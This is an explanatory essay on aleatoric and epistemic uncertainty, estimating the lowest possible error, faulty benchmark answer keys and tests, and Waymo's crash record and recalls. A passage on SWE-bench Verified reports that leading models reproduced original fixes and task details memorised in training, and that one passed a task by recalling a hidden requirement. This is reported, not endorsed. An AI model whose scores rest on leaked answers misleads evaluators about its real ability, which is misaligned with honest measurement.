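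Heiss and colleagues tested this on six text-classification tasks. When they added training examples, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six tasks with a large group of classifiers and on five with a small one. But the estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose on average, although adding examples should not have affected it. They describe the estimates as noisy and their experiments as too limited. Spending much money based on such estimates alone would be risky.

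### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

More data helps only if it comes from the right place. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, a June 2026 paper, proves this with a very small example.

Every case has an input of either 0 or 1. Before any cases are generated, someone tosses a fair coin in secret and records the result, 0 or 1, as J. The label is J when the input is 1, and a fresh coin toss independent of J when the input is 0. All the training cases have input 0, and the model has to predict the label of a case with input 1.

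The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the possible answers. Entropy is zero for a certain answer and log 2 (about 0.69, using natural logarithms) for two equally likely ones. Researchers commonly split it like this:

H(Y | data) = H(Y | J, data) + I(J; Y | data)

Here Y is the label to predict. H(Y | J, data), the uncertainty about Y that would remain after learning J, serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(J; Y | data), the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty about Y, serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

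In the example, anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is log 2. A million more training cases with input 0 would add only irrelevant coin tosses and leave the uncertainty at log 2, whereas a single case with input 1 would reveal J and bring the uncertainty to zero.

All the uncertainty here is epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the usual definition, which covers only uncertainty that more training data would remove. The paper therefore adds a third category for uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove.

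One could defend the usual definition by saying that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. The paper accepts this reading but points out that reducibility then depends on which data a person can collect. It also notes that people often use the term as though more of the same data were enough, for instance when they test a measure of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it shrinks as the training set grows.

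The asthma patients are a real example of this, because only records of asthmatics who received ordinary care could have begun to show how asthmatics would do at home.

Exact zeros like the one in the coin example are probably uncommon, but rare inputs come close. Suppose the label for input 1 matches J only 90% of the time. Learning J would remove 0.37 of the 0.69, and the rest is chance. If someone deliberately collects ten cases with input 1, the remaining epistemic uncertainty is below 0.01 by the paper's formula. If input 1 appears only once in a million ordinary cases, at least a quarter of the 0.37 remains until the training set reaches about 780,000 cases. This is a good argument for staging rare situations on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen on the road.

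The paper also proves that ordinary data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and Y are separate fair coins, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, learning J would reveal nothing about Y, so all log 2 of the uncertainty about Y counts as aleatoric. After the report, learning J would reveal Y, so the same uncertainty counts as epistemic. Predictions of Y are no worse than before, and learning J would now improve them. In general, for someone who reasons with the correct probabilities, new data cannot raise total uncertainty on average, so any average rise in the epistemic part comes with at least an equal fall in the aleatoric part.

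### The older dispute over the two words

Engineers were arguing about these categories long before the coin example. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that the choice between "aleatoric" and "epistemic" is ultimately subjective, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe in *Position*. Modellers use the words to say which uncertainties they intend to reduce. On this account, uncertainty is epistemic while an engineer is still gathering measurements and becomes aleatoric when the engineer stops. If the engineer later finds something else to measure, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again.

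Kirchhof and colleagues apply this to chatbots. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, no model can be sure from that message alone which date they want, because release dates differ between countries. But the model could ask which country they mean, so uncertainty that is irreducible given only the message can be reduced over the conversation.

Heiss and colleagues count uncertainty as aleatoric if removing it would take new features, whereas Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen sometimes count it as epistemic. But Heiss and colleagues avoid calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", since people can often measure more features. Both groups therefore accept that measuring more features can reduce this uncertainty, although they classify it differently.

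Researchers also disagree about whether aleatoric uncertainty depends on the type of model. Kirchhof and colleagues distinguish two schools. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of a chosen type would still make after training on unlimited data. The other counts only the variation that no model could explain from the inputs.

Suppose Y is exactly X², with X spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a developer uses only straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and its average squared error is 4/45, or about 0.089. For the school that fixes the type of model, this 0.089 is aleatoric, even though nothing in the example is random. For the school that looks only at the data, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the developer should try a curve. The Bayes error fits the data-only definition, because it allows every possible classifier. (Confusingly, Kirchhof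 and colleagues use the name "Bayes-optimality" for the school that fixes the type of model.)

Heiss and colleagues reply that the difference vanishes when the model is flexible enough, as a large neural network can be. That settles the definition, but a flexible network still has to learn the curve from limited data. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that the choice of words matters in practice. A developer who labels an error "aleatoric" may stop working on it even though a richer model or a new source of data would have reduced it.

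Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two explanations, and these two make opposite predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if measured by how much the explanations disagree, but near the minimum if measured by how many remain. The learner in the coin example is in this position, with J = 0 and J = 1 as the two explanations. The contradiction in that example therefore depends on measuring epistemic uncertainty by disagreement, although this is the common choice.

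Even with agreed definitions, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in a trained model. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who estimated both kinds with a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means they rank all the inputs in the same order. An engineer could use such estimates to find uncertain inputs but would learn very little about how to deal with them.

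### A police signal that the car could no longer see

On 8 May 2026, a driverless Waymo car came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

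This account comes from AutoSpies, a car news site that paraphrases Waymo's recall filing (26E087000) with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily hid the officer.

When the car moved, its sensors picked up only an open intersection with no officer in view. This is an ordinary sight, and the right response is nearly always to go. If, in one of every 10,000 such moments, an officer the car cannot see has told it to stop, a model that receives only the current view cannot distinguish that moment from the other 9,999. A model that always goes will be wrong once in 10,000 times. That error is irreducible with these inputs, so more training on single views will not help the model identify the exception.

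If the input also covers the preceding seconds, it includes the officer's signal. The two situations then no longer look alike, and a good enough model can keep the car where it is. The car had already received and obeyed the signal, so what it needed a few seconds later was either a record of the signal or a better rule for using that record. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a similar fault, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

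A memory would not have removed all doubt, since the officer might have waved the car on while traffic was in the way. But waiting a few seconds unnecessarily is a much less serious mistake than a collision.

The car also had no information about a vehicle approaching behind the obstruction, and earlier views may not have shown it. The car would not have needed this information if it had followed the officer's order to stay put, because it would not have driven into the vehicle's path. Developers therefore do not always have to measure a hidden cause, since another input can sometimes lead to the same safe action.

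AutoSpies writes that the car apparently forgot the order, but this is the site's interpretation. The software may have stored the order and wrongly treated it as expired. Either way, the car had received the information it needed. Waymo's remedy also suggests this, since the company dealt with the hand-signal problem by updating its software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. According to The Straits Times, Waymo finished the update on 6 November. Neither that report nor the one from AutoSpies describes how well the update works.

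Whether the car's uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on how one defines a training example. Heiss and colleagues point out that with data recorded over time, an example can be either a whole sequence or a single measurement. If the whole approach to the intersection is one example, the earlier views are extra features, and using them reduces aleatoric uncertainty. If each view is an example, the earlier views are extra data, and the same engineering work reduces epistemic uncertainty instead.

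### When nobody can change the inputs in time

The main objection to the optimistic view is that many decisions cannot wait for better inputs. The bank has to answer its two identical applicants now, even if a better form appears next year. Heiss and colleagues accept the term "irreducible" when the inputs and the population are fixed, as in a prediction contest. Yan and Rahal also allow the term, since they ask only that people state which information a claim about predictability depends on.

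This reply is correct, and it limits how far the optimistic view holds. If Waymo's software acted only on its current view of the scene, no better interpretation of that view could have recovered the order when the car moved off. The limit was real for the passenger, but it came from a choice the engineers had made months earlier about what the software should store, and they could have chosen differently. Much of the argument over "irreducible" error comes from confusing these two positions. Someone acting on a prediction needs to know how often it will be wrong with today's inputs, while someone designing the next system needs to know which inputs to add.

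Designers cannot add every input, however. A prediction made when a child is nine cannot use a bereavement that happens when the child is twelve. Other inputs exist, but people have good reasons not to use them. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge withheld genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy, and Yan and Rahal acknowledge that more detailed data bring ethical and legal problems. If a society decides that banks should not read medical records, banks will keep missing the defaults that those records would have predicted, so an error that could be removed in principle may still be permanent.

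The claim that *most* error can be removed has to be argued task by task. It is persuasive for the missed collapsed lungs, because a better-trained model could probably have spotted them in the X-rays. It is much less certain for school grades, because nobody knows which inputs are missing or whether anyone could collect them in time.

### Where physics may set a limit

Yan and Rahal open their paper with a passage from 1814 in which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object in nature, and so would be uncertain of nothing. If Laplace was right, every error could in principle be removed.

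*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes an exception to this view in modern physics. The roll of a die is random only to someone who does not track its motion in enough detail, but in standard quantum mechanics the randomness of radioactive decay is part of the physical law, and no richer model would make it predictable.

A radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying within one half-life. If standard quantum mechanics is right, no measurement made beforehand can help predict whether the atom will decay in that time, so the Bayes error is 50% whatever the inputs. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but they make the same predictions about what anyone can observe, so they would not lower this error.

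The limit shrinks quickly as the number of atoms grows. In a sample of 10<sup>20</sup> atoms, the number that decay in one half-life typically differs from its expected value by only about one part in ten billion. A system can therefore predict the total almost perfectly, even though it can't predict when any particular atom will decay.

Cameras bring this kind of randomness into ordinary AI systems because photons arrive at random. Even a complete description of the scene would not let anyone predict exactly how many photons a pixel will count. Engineers can still collect more light, so the limit set by physics applies to a particular exposure, not to the task of recognising a pedestrian at night.

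Most everyday uncertainty is probably more like the die, whose tumbling magnifies tiny differences in the throw. Such systems can be nearly as hard to predict as random ones. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely keeps the forecast useful for only about 3.3 more days, and the next 3.3 days require another tenfold improvement. Eventually, quantum randomness would limit how precise the measurements could be. Nobody knows how much a school grade or a loan default depends on quantum-scale events.

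## Can the lowest possible error be measured?

Yan and Rahal claim that nobody can know the limit, by which they mean the randomness that would remain after perfect measurement. But researchers can estimate the Bayes error for one fixed set of inputs on some tasks. This is usually difficult because each input in an ordinary data set has only one label. A photograph labelled "cat" may be one that everybody would call a cat or one that only 60% of people would.

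### Averaging the minority votes

Ishida and colleagues get round this by collecting many labels for each item. Their method is for tasks with two classes, and it treats the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that the label is correct. The smallest possible chance of error on an item is then the minority share. If c<sub>i</sub> is the share of annotators who choose the first label for item i, the estimate for n items is

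estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(c<sub>i</sub>, 1 − c<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose five images have majority shares of 1.0, 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 1.0. The minority shares are 0, 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.55 and average 0.11, or 11%. The image on which annotators split 60 to 40 contributes 8 of those 11 percentage points.

The calculation doesn't require training a model or using the images. A hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without releasing patient records. Ishida and colleagues prove a bound on the estimate's error. If the shares were exact probabilities, an estimate from 10,000 items would be within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time. For five images the same bound is 30 points, so the 11% figure only illustrates the arithmetic.

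In practice, only a limited number of people label each item, which makes the estimate of the Bayes error too low on average. Suppose people are equally likely to give an image either of two labels, and three people label it. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the minority share is zero. Otherwise it is one third. The average is 0.25, half the true value of 0.5. With 50 people the average rises to 0.44. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the estimate is never too high on average, and that the bias shrinks fastest for items on which nearly everyone agrees. By its formula, 50 annotators per item keep the bias below 0.3 percentage points if the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, but the bias could be up to 1.4 points if the Bayes error could be as high as 1%.

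### Estimates for clothes and conference papers

Ishida and colleagues tried the method on real images by paying online workers to label the 10,000 test pictures in FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They discarded answers that came too quickly, which left about 67 labels per picture. They then merged the ten classes into two groups: shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses in one, and everything else in the other. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%.

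For comparison, they trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on the original labels and scored it against one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each picture. It was wrong 3.85% of the time. On average, no model scored this way can beat the estimated lowest possible error, so a better model could lower the error by only about 0.4 percentage points on these labels. The room for improvement is probably even smaller, because a limited number of annotators biases the estimate downwards.

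They also estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, will accept a paper, a task without any agreed features. They averaged each paper's review scores, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimates for 2017 to 2023 ranged from 6.8% to 9.6%.

Those percentages are a limit only for someone who sees the average scores and nothing else, because the probabilities depend only on those scores. Someone who also read the reviewers' discussion might predict the decisions better. Ushio and colleagues, who repeat the exercise with nearly 33,000 papers, describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. The estimate doesn't support that description, because the labels are the conference's decisions, and nobody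 knows which of those were right.

### When a model seems to beat the Bayes error

Ishida and colleagues also estimated the Bayes error for the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used labels from an earlier project, CIFAR-10H, in which other researchers had asked about 50 people to label each of the 10,000 test images. They merged the ten classes into two groups in four different ways and compared the estimate for each with the test error of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier introduced in 2021. In all four cases, the model's error was lower than the supposed minimum. When separating animals from artefacts, it misclassified only five of the 10,000 images (0.05%).

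The Bayes error is the lowest possible error, so if a measured error falls below the estimated Bayes error, the measured error is too low, the estimate is too high, or the two figures belong to different tasks.

Luck can make the measured error too low in a small test. A model with a true error rate of 5% will make two or fewer mistakes in 100 cases about 12% of the time. Luck matters much less with 10,000 images, but the measured error may still be too low for other reasons. About 3% of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set, and researchers have spent years choosing methods that do well on this test. Ishida and colleagues therefore also tested the Vision Transformer on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced and on a newer set of fresh images. Its error rose slightly with the duplicates replaced and much more on the newer set, but it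 was still below the estimated Bayes error on both.

They concluded that the labels were the more likely explanation. Suppose 80% of annotators call a blurry shape an animal and the official label is also "animal". A model that answers "animal" has 0% error by the official label, but the estimated minimum error for that image is 20%. If the model were scored against a randomly chosen annotator instead, it would be wrong 20% of the time. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer this way, its error was about equal to the estimated limit or slightly above it.

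They infer that the model has reached, or nearly reached, the Bayes error for the CIFAR-10H labels. This seems right, but that error is the limit for predicting which label a random annotator will choose. Predicting the official labels is a different task, and the model makes only five mistakes on it, so the lowest possible error for that task is far lower.

### Correcting for what the annotators saw

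The two sets of labels differ because people made them in different ways. Each CIFAR-10 label came from the internet search term, such as "cat", used to find the picture. The pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people then only had to confirm the labels and remove mislabelled pictures. The CIFAR-10H annotators had a harder task and disagreed more, as they saw only the shrunken picture and had to choose among ten classes.

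The model is also given only the shrunken picture. Its near-perfect score suggests that the pixels usually contain enough information to recover the original label, even where people can't agree on it, so the annotators' disagreement partly measures the limits of human eyesight.

Ushio and colleagues try to remove this distortion by calibration, which means adjusting probabilities until they match how often things happen. If the share of annotators who chose "animal" averages 70% for a group of images, but 95% of those images have the official label "animal", the adjusted probability should be 95%. Their method requires this share and one official label for each image. It sorts the images by share, then uses isotonic regression to find the probabilities that best fit the official labels (by squared error) and never decrease as the share increases.

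Here is how it works on eight images.

| Share choosing "animal" | Official label | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not animal | 0% |
| 20% | Not animal | 0% |
| 30% | Not animal | 0% |
| 40% | Animal | 50% |
| 60% | Not animal | 50% |
| 70% | Animal | 100% |
| 80% | Animal | 100% |
| 90% | Animal | 100% |

The official labels are out of order only for the images with shares of 40% and 60%, so the method pools those two and gives both a probability of 50%. The raw shares give an estimated Bayes error of 25%. After calibration, only the two pooled images contribute to the estimate, which falls to 12.5%. Eight images are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for thousands.

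The method assumes that the annotators rank the images correctly. They may be too unsure about every image, as long as the images they think more likely to be animals really are more likely to be labelled as animals. It also assumes that each official label is drawn at random according to the true probabilities for that image. Under these assumptions, Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the Bayes error as the number of images grows. The guaranteed rate is slow because the main term in the bound on the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of images, so halving that term takes eight times as many images. If the shares also contain random noise, because only 50 people labelled each image, the bound has an extra term that more images do not reduce.

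Nobody can fully check the ranking assumption on real photographs, because that would require the true probabilities. It could easily fail, because shrinking a photograph may make a clear picture of a frog unrecognisable while barely affecting a picture that was ambiguous at full size. Annotators might then be less sure about the frog than about the ambiguous picture, although the frog's official label was never in doubt. In simulations without other noise, Ushio and colleagues found that the estimates stayed very close to the truth when fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order, and worsened as that share rose.

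Good calibration is also not enough by itself. If a classifier could perfectly separate two equally common classes, a method that gives every item a 50% probability of belonging to each class would still be perfectly calibrated, because half of the items belong to each. Yet the estimated Bayes error would be 50%, when the true value is zero. The probabilities must also distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones, which is why the ranking matters.

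On CIFAR-10, the raw shares gave a severe overestimate, and all the calibration methods that Ushio and colleagues tried gave much lower figures. On FashionMNIST, one method that sorts the pictures into 25 groups gave an estimate well above the error of a trained ResNet-18, which cannot be right if both figures refer to the same labels. Isotonic regression gave a plausible result on both. (The CIFAR-10 comparison is slightly loose. Ushio and colleagues count birds as animals, but take the Vision Transformer's 0.05% from the earlier paper, which lists birds with the artefacts.)

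A plausible estimate may still be wrong, so they also used a test called FeeBee, which adds a known amount of label noise. If someone replaces a share ρ of the labels with coin tosses, the Bayes error becomes

ρ/2 + (1 − ρ) × original Bayes error

If the original Bayes error is 2% and a fifth of the labels are replaced, the Bayes error rises to 11.6%. Nobody knows the original value for real data, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best known model. FeeBee uses this range to calculate the lowest and highest possible values at each noise level, and penalizes estimates that fall outside them. Isotonic regression did well on most data sets, with average penalties of about 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on FashionMNIST. Beta calibration, which assumes a particular formula for the distortion, had penalties of 2.4 and 8.8 points, respectively.

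FeeBee can expose bad estimators, but a perfect score doesn't show that an estimator is accurate. For example, an estimator that always returned ρ/2, the correct value if the original Bayes error were zero, would stay within the permitted range and score perfectly on every data set. The evidence therefore supports calibrating the shares, but it doesn't show how accurate the resulting estimates are. The method also handles only two classes so far.

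### How a faulty answer key creates a false limit

Calibration treats the official labels as the standard, but these can be wrong. If an exam has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on ten of them, a student who answers everything correctly will score 90. The wrong answers in the key can make the last ten questions look impossible when several strong models all stop improving near 90%. The key's mistakes may even count towards the Bayes error as formally defined, because the label is whatever the key contains. But correcting the key would remove this error without better inputs or a better model.

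FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, had many such mistakes. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in an update on 12 June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

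Epoch AI had already found a fault in January 2026 in the program that graded one problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. When it regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered the problem correctly but been marked wrong. Tier 4 then had 50 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. The January check found only one other faulty problem that had affected Tier 4 scores, but the June update corrected or removed 19.

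A perfect solver might still have scored above 58%, since some of the errors in the 42% may not have changed the final answer. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. If every flagged error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about two thirds.

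After the correction, all the models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on backlist, an aggregator that carries Epoch AI's announcements. In mid-June, *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied, put Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which suggests the remaining problems were far from impossible. But part of the rise could come from the removals alone. A model that had solved 20 of the 50 old Tier 4 problems, none of them among the seven removed, would go from 40% to 46.5% with the same 20 correct answers.

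SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had a similar fault in its automatic tests. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and the fix counts only if it passes tests hidden from the model. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

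They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it published examples that other engineers can check.

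The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved every task but failed all 82 faulty tests would score 83.6%. The best score was already close to that, at 80.9%, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the tests.

A model can exceed this kind of limit without getting better at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions, which means that the models had seen this material in training.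 A model can appear to beat the Bayes error in this way because it has extra information from the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified instead of correcting it, so there are no scores from before and after a repair. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

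If all 200 broken tasks had rejected correct solutions, no model could legitimately have scored above 72.6%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Models may also guess an unstated requirement or have memorized it in training. Faulty tests can therefore make scores too high or too low, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% doesn't reliably give the true ceiling.

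### What the estimates leave open

Even with perfect labels, an estimate of the Bayes error applies only to the inputs used to compute it. For patterns A and B from the earlier example, the estimator would correctly return 12% whether pattern B was pure chance or depended entirely on a factor that somebody could measure later.

For many outcomes, nobody can collect repeated labels. A child has only one set of grades at fifteen, and a borrower either repays a particular loan or doesn't. Fifty teachers could each predict a nine-year-old's future grades, but they could all agree and still be wrong. If all 50 had expected Bella to do well, the estimated error would have been zero, even though she went on to do badly because her father died.

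Calibration avoids part of this problem because it uses real outcomes. A bank could sort thousands of past applicants by credit score and fit the default rate at each level. It could then use those rates to estimate the lowest possible error for predictions based only on credit score.

These methods therefore support Lundberg and colleagues only in showing that people can sometimes estimate the irreducible error of a task as defined. They do not answer Yan and Rahal, who ask what any future measurement could achieve. For example, FashionMNIST's 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures are reduced copies of larger ones, in which Ishida and colleagues say the clothes are much clearer. The estimated minimum error of 3.48% is a good reason to stop looking for a better classifier of the small pictures, but finding the minimum for the larger ones would require showing them to annotators and counting the votes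 again.

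## Do rare failures run out as a system gains experience?

Driverless taxis offer the best public test of the long-tail argument. They have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and American regulators publish many of their failures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. Its record includes detailed information on how often the cars crash, but much less on how often they fail in ways nobody has seen before.

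### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of fatal crashes could still be well above zero. If such crashes happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

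By the statistical rule of three, a million miles without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below three per million miles, not that it is below one.

Human drivers set a demanding standard for self-driving cars. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has had around 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, used a rate of 1.09 and calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

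Waymo's commercial service has now driven almost that distance. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by the end of June. With no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human rate. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3.

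Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. That seems right, because if its cars had half the human rate, we would expect one or two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, which is too few to demonstrate the improvement.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so if a version went three months without a fatal crash, the rule would only put its rate below six per 100 million miles.

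By the same arithmetic, a situation that has never come up in 271 million miles may still occur once every 90 million miles, or about twice a year at the fleet's present pace.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo responds to the long-tail argument that scale has made many rare situations routine. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The company also argues that its cars' crash rates could not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars could not handle most of what people handle. The figures are Waymo's own and run to June 2026.

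| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Serious-injury crashes are common enough among human drivers for the comparison to be informative. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 of these crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. A count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction is probably at least 85% if the comparison is fair.

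Waymo tries to make its comparison with human drivers fair in several ways. It counts every crash it must report to the regulator, NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also compares crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because a crash between two human-driven cars involves two drivers. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles, so comparing an automated fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

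Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which favours Waymo in the comparison. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. Without the adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82% lower. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

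Waymo also cannot adjust for differences in the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow, so neither set of figures covers much driving in snow. The count of serious injuries depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where several of the failures that later worried regulators happened.

### What independent researchers found

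The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

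Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles in Austin. At the average rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with them there.

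Robotaxis on their way to collect a passenger have nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate for driverless crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a seat-belt entry in the federal crash reports to identify empty cars, and found that about half of the driverless cars were empty. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

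This matters less for Waymo's main claim than it may seem, because Jang compares crashes that have already happened, not how often crashes happen. Waymo also points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of crashes that set off an airbag is also 82% lower. A more reasonable objection is that the record covers a narrow set of places. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

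The independent results therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the streets where they operate. But the crash figures are less encouraging on the long-tail question of whether more experience keeps removing failures. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 220 million and 271 million. These are cumulative averages, so the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must also have been close to 82%.

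This could be because other drivers cause many of the crashes, rather than because developers have fixed the common problems and are now stuck in the long tail. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record are front-to-rear collisions, and Jang found that in serious crashes of this kind, the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. A car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver behind it who is looking at a phone. That driver's inattention is a hidden cause, and more experience with odd situations would not remove it. Waymo's expansion to new areas could also have hidden some improvement.

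### Making rare situations in simulation

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 100% result is less surprising given that Waymo designs its cars not to speed and they can't be drunk. More importantly for rare failures, a collection of human crashes doesn't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

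*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which dangerous events can arise from unscripted traffic. Its developers ran about 6,000 tests on the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. Sensor noise cannot explain the result, because they gave the software the exact positions of everything around it and the state of the traffic lights. The result shows that a simulator can produce plenty of failures in a short time, but it has no bearing on how well Waymo drives, since Waymo's software was not tested.

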